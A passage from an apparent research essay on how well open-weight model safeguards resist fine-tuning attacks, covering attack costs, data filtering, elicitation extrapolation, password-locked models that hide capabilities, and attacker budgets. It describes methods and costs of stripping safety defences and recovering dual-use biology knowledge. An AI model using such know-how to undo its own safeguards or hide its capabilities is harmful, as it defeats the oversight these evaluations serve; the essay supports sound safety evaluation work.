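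The attack stopped at 10,000 steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much more training would break the defence. It was still much longer than most attacks used in such tests. An appendix to *Deep Ignorance* lists the largest attacks in ten earlier papers that tried to recover dual-use biology knowledge from models with at least a billion parameters. The table below adds Zloczower and colleagues' attack, which targeted harmful answers in general, and an approximate cost for each attack. The costs assume that every attack used a model and examples of the same size as in *Deep Ignorance*, where one run cost at most $102, or about 0.064 cents per example processed.

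| Study | Most distinct examples | Most steps | Examples processed, at most | Approximate cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hu and colleagues | 15 | 8 | 32 | 2 cents |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | 2 | 20 | 40 | 3 cents |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 | 15 | 60 | 4 cents |
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 16 | 1,024 | 65 cents |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | $2 |
| Qian and colleagues | 735 | 1,470 | 5,880 | $4 |
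| Deeb and Roger | 628 | 1,570 | 6,280 | $4 |
| Muhamed and colleagues | 1,273 | 398 | 12,736 | $8 |
| Zloczower and colleagues | 9,000 | 3,375 | 27,000 | $17 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 500 | 64,000 | $41 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 1,000 | 64,000 | $41 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 10,000 | 160,000 | $102 |

These are the sizes of the attacks that researchers ran, and some defences broke much earlier. The number of examples processed is the number of steps times the largest batch size. It may be too high for some papers, because the longest run didn't necessarily use the largest batches. The entry for TAR may be too low, because it doesn't include the later claim of 5,000 steps. A 5,000-step run with batches of the same size would cost about $410. But Qi and colleagues needed only 1,000 steps to break TAR, so the higher figure wouldn't make TAR a stronger defence.

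### Looking up what the model doesn't know

Filtering removes knowledge from the model, but an attacker can supply that knowledge in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the abstract with the answer, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstracts, every defence they tested failed, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking.

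This is a serious weakness, because anyone can easily give an open-weight model a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues respond that a person who can find the right paper with a search tool could also read it without the model's help, so the model may add little. That argument is more convincing for questions that a single abstract can answer than for projects that require finding, comparing and applying dozens of papers. Human experts are better than novices at searching the literature in their own field, and Casper and colleagues suspect that the same is true of models, though they knew of no direct test in large models. If they are right, a filtered model with a search tool would still do worse than an unfiltered model with the same tool.

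O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by adding false information to the final phase of training, using biology papers that Claude had rewritten with errors. This slightly slowed the fine-tuning attack as measured by multiple-choice questions, but on other tests it often made the models better at answering questions about biological threats. The researchers suspect that even false papers helped the models guess by making them more familiar with the subject.

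### Weaker results elsewhere

Filtering has worked less well in other models. Casper and colleagues describe OpenAI's filtering of the gpt-oss training data as ineffective. That result is hard to compare with *Deep Ignorance* because developers rarely publish how much they filtered or how. OpenAI had also only reduced some of its biology datasets, so gpt-oss probably learned a lot of biology that O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter would have removed.

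A defence's resistance also depends on the type of behaviour it targets. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, which had removed toxic and harmful text from the training data of one. After 1,218 steps of fine-tuning, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the other. Their explanation is that useful scientific help requires precise facts, which only a small share of documents contain. Being rude or going along with a harmful request requires no such facts, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text.

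The developers of Evo 2, a biology model that learns from genetic sequences instead of text, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) tested how quickly fine-tuning would restore the missing knowledge in the 7-billion-parameter version. The researchers trained the model on some of the missing viruses and checked how well it predicted the sequences of others. Within 50 steps, it predicted the sequences of close relatives as well as it predicted harmless ones. That took 0.72 H100 hours, or about $2 at $3 an hour. For more distant relatives, 1,000 steps helped only modestly in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

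They also tested how well the model's scores for mutations in viruses that infect humans matched laboratory measurements. After 2,000 steps, which cost about $87, less than the *Deep Ignorance* attack, the correlation rose from 0.034 to 0.164, approaching that of a model trained without such a filter. A correlation of 0.164 is still weak, and predicting the effects of mutations is far short of designing a working virus. The result agrees with Maiwald and colleagues' findings for protein models.

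Even for language models, the apparent strength of a filter depends heavily on how researchers measure recovery. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained models with up to a billion parameters on web text with most of its medical content removed, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous field. They fine-tuned the models on medical papers and counted how many tokens a filtered model needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered one. The billion-parameter model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 times fewer than the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood.

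The tests used different models and subjects, and they also defined a successful attack differently. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer difficult questions, and a model can probably learn the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it can do that. A developer should therefore report more than the number of tokens withstood, and the threshold H in the inability claim has to specify what the attacker is trying to recover.

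Besides filtering the data, Glarou and Jaggi's own defence trains the model at regular intervals during pretraining to get worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. With this defence, the billion-parameter model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and its general performance hardly suffered. At the *Deep Ignorance* rate of $102 for 305 million tokens, the attack would still cost only about 70 cents, and probably less because the model is much smaller.

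The defence also took more tokens to undo in larger models, with the number rising from 390,000 at 113 million parameters to 2.09 million at a billion. But larger models also train on more text, and as a share of pretraining tokens, the attack shrank from about 0.017% to 0.010%. Part of this decline may be because Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker version of the defence on the largest model.

### The distance to $1 million

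Post-training defences have been tested against attacks costing up to about $40, and most of the defences failed. The best result for filtering covers attacks costing about $100 on a language model, and it holds only if nobody also gives the model the information that was filtered out. One million dollars is nearly 10,000 times as much. All 84 of Zloczower and colleagues' runs, including those on undefended models, would together cost only about $1,400 at the rate in the table.

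The gap is smaller as a share of pretraining compute, but it is still almost 300-fold. The *Deep Ignorance* attack used 0.055% of the compute used to train the model, while $1 million would be about 16% of the estimated $6.3 million cost of training gpt-oss-120b. More tests on 7-billion-parameter models can't close this gap, because an attacker with $1 million could train such a model from scratch many times over. Evidence about attackers with seven-figure budgets has to come from much larger models, but these studies have mostly tested defences on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

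The tests come closer to a serious budget on data. O'Brien and colleagues gave their simulated attacker the biology papers from WMDP, whose datasets and tests they say cost over $200,000 to make. The papers alone would have cost less, since that sum also covered the test questions and material on chemistry and cybersecurity. O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not very many, since anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get, potentially costing tens of thousands of dollars and requiring help from experts. They leave open how much a cheaper, worse dataset would weaken the attack.

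Only OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed a seven-figure compute budget, and OpenAI has not published the test's actual cost. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release adversarial fine-tuning tests.

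## From what was tested to what is claimed

The simplest way to support a claim about a $1 million attacker is to spend $1 million attacking the model. A large developer could afford that. METR's (2024) example protocol for measuring how well models can carry out harmful tasks on their own was meant to take a small team about a month and a few million dollars. But academic groups rarely have that much money, and even a large developer is unlikely to give its testers the two years that an attacker might take. Evaluators therefore usually test a smaller budget than their claim covers, and have to estimate what an attacker could do with the full budget.

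The elicitation gap is the difference between what an evaluation got a model to do and what someone else could get it to do. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out that there is always some way to raise a model's score, so evaluators have no obvious stopping point. They could put in more effort than the attacker would, but the paper considers this probably too conservative and leaves the right amount open. The conservative option makes more sense for an open-weight release, because the developer can't recall it.

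Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes this option as replacing the attacker with a red team at least as dangerous. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors would probably be larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists likely to try. The developer then only has to compare labour and skills, without extrapolating. But Redwood doubts that any developer can find a stand-in for the entire machine-learning research community, whose improved methods would reach everyone who has the weights.

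### Extending the curve

Under METR's protocol, evaluators measure a model's capability, adjust the score for further elicitation, and compare the result with a threshold. If the developer plans to release the weights, the adjustment has to cover fine-tuning by other people. Evaluators can estimate this adjustment by measuring the model at several spending levels, fitting a curve to the scores, extending the curve to the claimed budget, and adding a margin for error.

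Suppose the threshold is 60 points on a test of some dangerous skill. The developer's best attack scores 28 points with a budget of $12,500, 32 with $25,000, 36 with $50,000 and 40 with $100,000, so each doubling adds 4 points. The developer wants to make a claim about a $1 million attacker, which leaves

log₂(1,000,000 / 100,000) ≈ 3.3 doublings

untested. The table shows four things that could happen over that stretch.

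| Above $100,000 | Score at $1 million | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The score stops rising | 40 | 20 points below the threshold |
| Each doubling adds half as much as the one before | 43.6 | 16.4 points below |
| Each doubling still adds 4 points | 53.3 | 6.7 points below |
| The attacker spends $600,000 on expert-written data, which adds 20 points, and the rest as before | 68 | 8 points above |

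All four fit the measured scores perfectly. In the last case, the first $400,000 raises the model's score to 48 points, and the $600,000 dataset raises it to 68. The cheaper tests could not have revealed this second increase, because a $100,000 budget cannot buy the dataset.

Measurement error also grows with distance. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, and x counts doublings, the standard error of the fitted line at $1 million is

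2 × √(1/4 + (3.3 + 1.5)² / 5) ≈ 4.4 points.

The 1/4 comes from having four measurements, 1.5 is the distance in doublings from their midpoint to the $100,000 test, and 5 measures how widely they are spread. The 95% range is therefore 53.3 plus or minus 8.7, which puts its upper end at 62, above the threshold. A single measured score would have a range of only plus or minus 3.9. So even if the trend is exactly a straight line, this developer can't support the $1 million claim with much confidence. Further tests at $200,000 and $400,000 would cut the untested stretch to 1.3 doublings but cost another $600,000.

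The scores should come from the best attack possible within each budget. It is much easier to vary one thing, such as the number of training steps, and keep the data and tools the same, but the resulting curve covers only that part of the budget. Each point also needs several runs, since the order of the training examples alone can change the result. METR asked OpenAI to plot gpt-oss's scores against run-time compute for both biology and cybersecurity, and it reports that OpenAI provided such plots for one evaluation.

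The measure of capability matters too, because a percentage score can't rise above 100 and so flattens when a test becomes too easy. On a very hard test, it may stay at zero while the model improves. METR's protocol is meant to avoid this by sorting tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as the one before. The success rates at each level are added to get a total, L, which is converted to a time of 4^L / 60 hours. A model that succeeds on all the shortest tasks, and on 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of those at the next four levels, gets an L of 3.34, or about 1.7 hours. Extrapolation would require this score to rise smoothly with more computing, which METR had not verified by experiment.

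### When the curve goes flat

A flat curve is less reassuring than it looks because it shows only that spending more on one method no longer improves the model. A different method might still improve it.

In another study, METR (2024) ran agents built on GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. Their success rates all levelled off by 500,000 tokens per task. The raw pretrained model reached 5%, and a later version that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions reached 30%. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step, which raised the rate to 38%. Someone who tested only the raw model with more tokens would have seen its success rate level off at 5%, with no sign that a sixfold improvement was possible.

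Evaluators can get some idea of why a curve has flattened by reading the failed attempts. In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) calls a failure spurious, such as a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions, if it has an easy fix that works on almost any task. METR says evaluators should fix these failures or count the attempts as successes. A real failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. METR also describes tradeoffs, where an easy fix for one kind of task might make the model worse at others. It based these categories on experience and had not tested them.

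This makes OpenAI's flat cyber results for gpt-oss less reassuring. Many of the failures happened because the model gave up on promising approaches too early, which METR's guidelines list as a tradeoff. A company that sells a general assistant might reject a fix that makes the model worse at other work, but someone who only wants a hacking tool would accept it. But OpenAI's attempts to improve the model did little, so the fix may not be easy.

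### Hiding a capability on purpose

Evaluators normally don't know a model's true maximum, so they can't tell how much capability their tests missed. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, got around this by hiding the capability themselves. They trained a model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In coding, for example, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated the poor answers of the far smaller Pythia-1B. The score with the password gave them a known maximum, which they then tried to reach by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

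On coding, mathematics and explaining errors in code, 512 good examples were little better than four, and one was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each had its own password.

With examples written by a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below its own ceiling, however many examples the researchers used. Adding more examples eventually stopped helping whether they were good or poor, but only the good ones had brought the model near its ceiling. An evaluator who didn't know the ceiling could not have told the two cases apart from the shape of the curve. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the evidence from Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which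 used examples from an earlier version of Claude. Examples written by people can have the same problem if the model's best strategy isn't one a person would use.

When the researchers had no good examples but could recognize a right answer, they used reinforcement learning. In one method, the model wrote 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, and they trained it on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B and rarely got anything right, so there was little to reward. The same problem arises in any test where every attempt fails, and more spending may not help until the attacker finds a way to get a first success.

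How the researchers hid the skill also affected how many examples it took to unlock. In a toy task with models of only 18 million parameters, models locked during their original training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked by later fine-tuning. That difference is one or two doublings of the data budget, so a 3.3-doubling gap could easily hide it.

These experiments probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained the strong behaviour into the model shortly before hiding it, and a skill that a model hides for other reasons may be harder to bring out. The experiments also cover only skills that the right prompt could reveal, so they don't measure what a modifier can add with new data or tools.

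### Predicting attacks that nobody tried

Another approach is to check whether the attacks in a test predict the success of attacks left out of it. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tried this on 65 versions of Llama 3 8B from which various methods had supposedly removed knowledge related to biological weapons. They used five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that tampered with the model's weights or internal activations. They treated the prompt attacks as ones an evaluator had not thought of, and asked whether the success of the tampering attacks gave a cautious estimate of how well the prompt attacks would work.

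On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an attack that it had kept secret from most of the team, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. Using tampering results to help predict the success of the worst prompt attack also raised the correlation between predicted and actual success from 0.77 to 0.83.

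This evidence is useful for a company that keeps its weights private, because its users can mostly change only the prompt. It is much less useful for an open release, where the untried attack may be a longer fine-tuning run, better data or a new way of changing the weights. Che and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks were all very short, and they did not test whether the results of low-effort tampering predict those of high-effort tampering.

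Some of their results suggest that such predictions would be difficult. Three underlying patterns explained 89% of the variation in attack success, which makes it sound as though a few well-chosen attacks could represent the rest. But the two kinds of harmful fine-tuning stood apart from the other attacks, and their results varied a lot even between themselves. Against TAR, only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the score by more than 10 points. An evaluator who picked three of the nine at random would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. (The TAR models wrote so poorly that few people would have wanted to use them anyway.)

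A developer can't test every possible attack, since attacks can vary in data, learning rate, length and training method. Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows in general which combinations a test must include and which are redundant. A developer who runs every attack in *TamperBench* therefore still has to argue that those attacks represent what a much richer attacker could do.

### How large a margin

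A margin covers whatever the extrapolation missed. Developers can state it as a gap in score, as a multiple of training compute, or by comparison with a stronger model.

A gap in score is the easiest to explain. The developer requires the projected score to fall, say, 10 points below the threshold. METR experimented with GPT-4 to find out how big such a gap should be. Its own work added 8 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. With an error of about 6 points on each score, the true gain could be anything from roughly zero to 16 if the errors were independent. In the worked example, another 8 points would be enough to take the straight-line estimate from 53 to 61, just over the threshold.

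This kind of margin assumes that later improvements will be about as large as earlier ones, and that a one-point gain means the same on different tests. METR gave reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. It had chosen tasks on which the agents' results were likely to differ, which may have inflated the gain. But it could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, and it thought that full access to the weights, which anyone modifying an open-weight model has, might have given much better results.

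The margin can also be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the multiple of training compute that would improve the model as much as a given enhancement does. AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation gave the same improvement as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A cautious developer could therefore require that the model stay below the threshold even if it had been trained with 20 times the compute. To check this, the developer needs a series of similar models of different sizes and has to assume that dangerous skills grow predictably across the series. Separate improvements may also combine to exceed the margin. If a browser and better training data are each equivalent to 5 times the training compute, and their effects multiply, together they are equivalent to 25 times.

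A twentyfold compute margin doesn't show that a model is safe against an attacker with 20 times the tested budget. Well-chosen fine-tuning or tools can raise a particular skill by far more than spending the same money on extra pretraining would.

OpenAI based its margin for gpt-oss on a comparison with a stronger model, o3. This helps because many errors in the tests affect both models and partly cancel out. But the comparison is reliable only if the developer judged the reference model correctly and elicited its full capabilities too.

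The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include AI developers, adds a condition in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025). The reference model must either have been safe without safeguards or have relied on safeguards that the new model will also have. An open-weight developer can't normally use the second option. The Forum also warns that extrapolating from benchmarks becomes less reliable close to a threshold, where a small rise in score could reflect meaningful progress towards a dangerous capability. A margin that is ample for a weak model may therefore be too small for one close to the threshold.

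It may be better to apply the safety margin to the budget itself. Che and colleagues compare model testing to construction, where engineers design buildings to withstand loads several times greater than they expect. Similarly, a developer could test a model with $3 million and claim that it withstands a $1 million attack. A developer with only $100,000 for testing could claim $30,000. This claim is weaker, but the developer doesn't have to guess what happens over the 3.3 untested doublings between $100,000 and $1 million. The developer still has to show that its testers' skill, data and tools were at least as good as the attackers'.

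### What developers should report

The Frontier Model Forum recommends matching elicitation to what relevant attackers could realistically achieve with their resources. When a new model is only slightly better than the last, evaluators may be able to use earlier tests to estimate the gains, but a larger advance calls for more experiments. The Forum also recommends allowing for better techniques, or treating the results as valid for a limited time.

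Company policies already contain similar language. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that says resources for elicitation "should be extrapolated out" to those available to the relevant attackers. The reviewers gave the policy 75% on this point, but wanted to know what resources it assumed attackers had and how much compute the company used for fine-tuning. Without those two figures, outsiders can't tell how far the company extrapolated.

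Published test results have had similar gaps. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that none of the model reports it examined gave full details of elicitation or specified what result would disprove its conclusion about the model's capabilities. Such a result is easy to specify for an extrapolated claim. The developer in the worked example could say in advance that the claim fails if anyone scores above 60 for less than $1 million.

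In its guidelines, METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that they believe their margin is large enough. Ideally, another team would then try to beat the score, and evaluators would later compare their projections with what people actually achieved. An open-weight release makes these checks unusually easy because outside researchers can attack the same model. If they beat the projection, the developer can use the size of the error to set a better margin for the next release.

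## Worst-case, realistic and cost-conscious attackers

Testing with three times the attacker's budget only helps if the developer has picked the right attacker. Cryptographers face a similar choice when they decide how long a key should be. A key is a secret number that protects data, and longer keys of the same type take more work to break. In a 2015 blog post, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein described three ways to choose the length, which also apply fairly well to model releases.

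### Three ways to size a key

Some designers try to make an attacker likely to fail by making the system cost more to break than the attacker can spend. How much protection this gives depends on the attack. Some attacks almost never work below a certain cost and almost always work above it. With others, the chance of success rises gradually with spending. If designers of a system facing the second kind use the median cost, at which the attack succeeds half the time, an attacker with slightly less to spend may still have a 40% chance of success.

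Bernstein designs systems so that an attacker who uses all the available resources has at most a one-in-a-billion chance of success, which requires longer keys.

The "attacker economist" approach allows shorter keys because it assumes that nobody will pay more for an attack than they expect to gain. One proponent argued in 2000 that it made no sense to spend $10 million breaking a key worth $10,000. If V is the attacker's benefit and R is the attacker's resources, the designer only has to resist attacks that cost up to min(V, R), which is usually much less than R.

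Bernstein objects to this because attackers don't always compare costs and benefits rationally, and because the comparison leaves out any damage beyond the attacker's own gain. He adds that the benefit is very hard to value, since it depends on how each application uses the key. He is more hopeful about estimating attackers' resources.

His last objection is that people who take this approach overestimate the work needed per target. Breaking one 160-bit elliptic-curve key takes about 2^80 operations. Breaking a million of them together takes about 2^90, or 2^70 each, which is roughly a thousandth of the work for a single key. These savings don't matter if the attacker lacks the computing power to break even the first key.

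### Applying them to a model release

The economist approach suits people who would modify a model to make money, but some have other motives. A ransomware gang that expects to make $1 million has no reason to spend $5 million on a modification. But Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, wasn't seeking profit when it spent about $69 million in 2026 dollars on its sarin programme, according to Zhang. Zhang puts the cost of the September 11 attacks at about $900,000, a tiny fraction of the damage they did. Hobbyists who modify models for recognition also have no dollar benefit to put into the formula.

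The objection about cost per target is even stronger for models than for keys, because copying a modified model costs almost nothing.

It is rarely possible to guarantee that an attacker will fail. A cryptographer can double the work of guessing a simple secret key by adding one bit, with little effect on users, but the developer of an open-weight model has no similar adjustment to make. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning will undo any safeguard, so a developer who wanted certainty would have to release a much weaker model.

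Tests can't establish that an attack has only a one-in-a-billion chance of working. To show with 95% confidence that it works less than once in a billion runs, a developer would need about three billion runs without a success. At $102 each, the estimated cost of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, those runs would cost about $300 billion and cover only one method. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

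A developer can still be nearly certain about a very weak model, such as OpenAI's Privacy Filter, because an attacker would have little use for it. For most large models, the developer can only try to show that the attacker will probably fail. The developer should then give the attacker's chance of success at the stated budget as well as the most likely cost of an attack. If the best estimate for the cost of a dangerous modification is $2 million, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of two, an attacker with $1 million has a substantial chance of success.

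The chance that at least one of several attackers succeeds is also hard to estimate, because they all start from the same weights. If no cheap method exists, they all fail, and if one exists, several of them may find it. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 65% if their results are independent, but only 10% if they all succeed or fail together. The true figure is probably in between.

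### What "worst case" means in OpenAI's test

OpenAI titled its gpt-oss paper *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* and says in the introduction that it wanted to find the ceiling for misuse. But in the section on the assumed attacker, OpenAI says it simulates "a realistic adversary" who has seven figures to spend on GPU time and can't train an equal model from scratch.

These descriptions are compatible if "realistic" refers to the attacker's budget and "worst-case" to the most dangerous thing the attacker could do with it. In the notation of the full claim, B is realistic and the maximum over M(B, T) is the worst case. The finding doesn't cover states or rival AI companies that could build a comparable model themselves, though someone who reads only the title could easily think it covers everyone.

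Even within that budget, the test gave the attacker training software that OpenAI's model card calls "field-leading", but not generous amounts of data or time. Better software may make up for some of the limits on data and time, but nobody has measured how much.

In Bernstein's terms, OpenAI found that one kind of well-funded attacker will probably fail. This finding is useful but much weaker than the paper's title suggests. A clearer description would be "the most we could achieve with this budget", with the budget stated.

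### How much attackers can spend

The best-known scale of attacker budgets comes from research on the theft of model weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) consulted security experts and defined five tiers of attacker in *Securing AI Model Weights*. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reused these tiers for the theft of research secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The last column of the table shows how much H100 time each tier's whole budget would buy at $3 an hour.

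| Tier | People | Time | Budget, up to | H100 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amateurs | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | 330 |
| Professional opportunists | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | 3,300 |
| Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Several months | $1 million | 330,000 |
| Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 | A year | $10 million | 3.3 million |
| Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | 330 million |

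OpenAI's assumed attacker falls between the third and fourth tiers. The tiers are points on a continuum, and the last two budgets differ by a factor of 100.

RAND's figures for money and time apply to open-weight models better than its descriptions of expertise do. Attackers don't have to steal weights that are already public, so they can spend the whole budget on modifying them. But ten experienced hackers may know little about training models and nothing about biology. The budgets may also leave out some staff costs. At $200,000 a year each, the 100 people in the fourth tier would cost $20 million, twice the tier's total budget. If that budget excludes salaries, the attacker has more to spend on chips and data than if it had to cover them.

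RAND also warns that an extra operation costs a state much less than building the capability from scratch, because the state has already paid for its people and equipment. A government laboratory with idle chips and biologists on staff might spend very little new money on a modification that would cost an attacker without those resources $5 million. Developers should therefore estimate a modification's cost from the market price of the resources it uses, rather than from what a particular attacker would pay.

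Past attackers mostly had small budgets. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Some plots took a long time, though. Among 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, about a quarter took more than nine months, and 98% were over within three years. The spending figures come from a time when money could not buy a capable AI model. If a release lets people turn money into dangerous capability, some may spend more.

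A developer can also set the budget according to who is likely to attack. For hobbyists and others in the open-source community who want to remove a model's refusals, it might assume at least $1 million, and possibly much more. This budget exceeds what most hobbyists have because a community can pool its work and one well-funded member can share the result. For a state or a large terrorist group, the developer might assume 1% to 10% of the cost of training the model from scratch.

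The percentage rule gives odd results for cheaper models. The GPU time needed to train gpt-oss-120b costs about $6.3 million, so the rule would give a state a budget of $63,000 to $630,000, less than the hobbyists' budget. The state's budget reaches $1 million only if the model cost at least $10 million to train (at 10%) or $100 million (at 1%). For a model that cost $1 billion, the state would get $10 million to $100 million, far more than the hobbyists are likely to have.

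### The cost of training an equal model

If modifying a released model costs more than training an equally dangerous one, the attacker will train their own. *Gradient Immunity* (2026), which proposes locking the small part of a model's weights that matters most for safety, uses this argument to narrow its claim, and its experiments cover only attackers with far fewer resources than it took to train the released model. A much richer attacker could train or repurpose another model, so protecting the released one would matter less.

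The $6.3 million for gpt-oss-120b understates the limit because it covers only the GPU time for a single successful training run. If the whole project needed ten times as much, as in the *Deep Ignorance* study, the limit would be about $63 million. But an attacker who only wants help with hacking doesn't need a good general assistant, and may be able to train a narrower model for less. The limit also falls as training gets cheaper.

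For larger models, the limit excludes very few attackers. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Only RAND's top tier of attackers could pay that much. A developer releasing the weights of a model like GPT-4 would have to consider modifications costing tens of millions of dollars.

This limit applies to the cost of the modification, however much money the attacker has, so it doesn't justify ignoring rich attackers. Suppose a dangerous modification of gpt-oss-120b cost $1 million. A state with $10 million could train its own model for $6.3 million in GPU time, but the released weights would save it $5.3 million and probably months of work. Without them, it might not have started the project.

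There may be no promising way to stop very well-funded attackers from fine-tuning a model, but a defence that held at every budget below the cost of training from scratch would still be very useful. It would be even more useful if governments could detect large training runs, because attackers who gave up on the released model would then have to train their own, which would be both expensive and easy to notice.

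### When another open model is the easier route

An attacker may also have no reason to modify a new model if an older open-weight model is easier to make dangerous. Suppose people can already raise an older model to the threshold H for $400,000. If raising the new model to H costs $2 million, its release adds nothing to this danger. If it costs only $100,000, the release matters most for attackers who have between $100,000 and $400,000, because they couldn't reach H before. It also lowers the cost for attackers with more money.

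This uses the economist's reasoning but doesn't require estimating the attacker's benefit. An attacker who wants a certain capability will normally choose the cheaper way to get it, whatever it is worth to them, so the developer only has to compare two costs. This assumes the attacker knows about both options.

Developers usually compare scores instead. To estimate roughly what a modified rival of gpt-oss could do, OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product that appears to use DeepSeek R1 with a browser, rather than fine-tuning the rivals itself. This comparison doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend to make gpt-oss or DeepSeek R1 dangerous.

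Two models with similar scores can also differ greatly in how much hardware it takes to modify them. The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b matched Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, but fully retraining it takes at least 14 H200s, compared with 114 for Kimi K2. An attacker who could find 14 connected chips but not 114 would benefit from the gpt-oss release despite the similar scores. OpenAI acknowledges that it treated scores as the only factor in marginal risk, and that ease of fine-tuning could also matter.

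Özcan and colleagues criticize OpenAI's comparison for relying on "a moving target" and an internal framework, without outside oversight. Within weeks after gpt-oss came out, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Another developer could then use those models as a baseline, although nobody had published evidence that they were safe.

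The baseline can also rise in small steps. Suppose the dangerous threshold is 60 points, the best open-weight model scores 40 after modification, and every developer promises to release nothing more than 3 points better than the best existing model. After seven releases, the best model could score 61, even though every developer kept the promise and each release added little. This is why OpenAI recommends considering absolute risk as well as the comparison with existing models.

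A developer could avoid the problem by comparing every release with the models available on a fixed date, or by refusing to release anything above an absolute threshold. Neither rule is perfect, because once someone has released a model above the threshold, withholding an equally dangerous one may protect nobody. That is a fair reason to compare new models with those already available after the threshold has been crossed, but it doesn't justify the small steps that lead up to it.

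### Publishing a curve instead of one budget

A developer could publish a curve showing the most dangerous capability it reached at each level of spending, instead of choosing a single budget. Readers could then look at the budget of the attacker they worry about, such as $10,000 for a lone attacker or $10 million for a state. If the developer drew the same curve for the best existing open-weight model, readers could also see at which budgets the release makes a difference.

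OpenAI's paper contains parts of such a curve. One chart shows biology scores rising with the number of fine-tuning steps, and another shows how many hacking challenges gpt-oss solves as the number of attempts increases. Neither chart shows what an attacker would have to pay.

In an invented example, models X and Y both give an attacker with $1 million a 5% chance of making the model dangerous, but the chances differ at other budgets, so the result at one budget isn't enough to compare them. The table also gives the number of serious attempts expected over two years and the extra harm from each success, in dollars. A success by the state adds less harm than one by the organised group because the state already has other ways to do harm.

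| Attacker | Budget | Attempts | Extra harm per success | Chance with X | Chance with Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small cell | $10,000 | 100 | $50 million | 0.1% | 2% |
| Organised group | $1 million | 4 | $500 million | 5% | 5% |
| State | $10 million | 1 | $100 million | 60% | 10% |

For each attacker, the expected harm is the number of attempts times the chance of success times the extra harm. The total is $5 million + $100 million + $60 million = $165 million for model X, and $100 million + $100 million + $10 million = $210 million for model Y. Y is much harder for the state to modify, but it is worse overall because there are so many small cells.

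The ranking depends heavily on guesses. If a success by the state would also do $500 million of extra harm, the totals become $405 million for X and $250 million for Y, and X is worse. Nobody has good figures for how many groups will try or how much harm they would do. This is a good reason to publish the curve separately from any estimate of harm, so that others can use their own figures.

Sharing changes the example even more. Suppose each organised group that succeeds has a 50% chance of publishing its modified model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one group publishes is 1 − 0.975^4, or about 10%. If we count only the small cells that download the published model, and return to the original $100 million for the state, the expected harm rises to about $646 million for X and $682 million for Y. Most of that harm now comes from the 5% chance of success at $1 million,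 which is the same for both models. A single budget is therefore a reasonable summary if it belongs to the best-resourced group likely to share its work.

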